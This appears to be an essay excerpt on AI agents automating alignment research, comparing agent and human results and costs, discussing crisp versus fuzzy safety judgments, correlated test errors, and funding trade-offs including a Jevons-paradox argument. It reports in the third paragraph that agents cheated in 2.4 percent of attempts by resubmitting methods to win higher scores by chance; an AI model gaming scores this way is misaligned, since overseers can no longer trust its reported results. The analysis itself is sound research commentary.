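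Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working the full eight hours.

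The contest somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Luck can't explain most of the result, though, because the agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. For problems like these, a shortage of initial ideas from experienced researchers no longer seems to be what limits progress.

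The agents still needed a person to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some dangerous failures are too new or too rare to have a test yet, so an agent has no score to improve. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why deciding whether a model is safe may stay difficult. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can check the answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, while deciding what the experiment implies about a much more capable model is a fuzzy one that people are often bad at.

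Combining evidence is another example. Suppose that three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but they could all miss it 10 percent of the time if they share a mistaken assumption. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand inexpensive experiments run by such agents may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

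Cheaper methods should also make it more valuable to get companies to use them. If a method stops 40 percent of failures where companies use it, and they use it half the time, it prevents 20 percent of all failures. Persuading them to use it 60 percent of the time would prevent another 4 percent of all failures. If agents improve the method so that it stops 80 percent of failures where it is used, the same persuasion would prevent another 8 percent, so organizational and legal work becomes twice as valuable even if nobody describes the problem differently.

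That doesn't mean organizational work will get more money. In the earlier example, if agents let a funder run ten technical projects for the price of one, the next $1 million spent on technical work would prevent $30 million of harm. Spending it on the organizational project would prevent only $1.8 million, even if that project became twice as effective. A funder would choose the technical work until the known faults ran out, and each new model may bring new ones. So at first, cheap research probably favors problems that people can state technically, and makes organizational work the better use of money only later, if at all.

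Bowkis and colleagues expect that as agents take over more research, people will act more like a funding body, judging results and deciding what to study next. They count that as one of the fuzzy tasks, but it may not favor lawyers or sociologists, because understanding the results will still take technical knowledge. Experienced alignment researchers could benefit instead, moving from running experiments to choosing them.

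Casper told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt work on automated alignment, because making AI safer to deploy encourages companies to deploy more of it. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines can increase the total amount of coal people burn. Suppose that 100 deployments each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, for an expected total of one accident. If a new method halves the risk per deployment, the expected total rises to 1.5 if companies respond with 300 deployments, but falls to 0.75 if they respond with 150.

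Casper's conclusion therefore requires deployment to more than double when the risk halves. He finds that plausible but has not measured it. A legal limit on deployment could prevent the increase while keeping the safer method, so the Jevons argument supports funding governance at least as much as it supports stopping alignment research.
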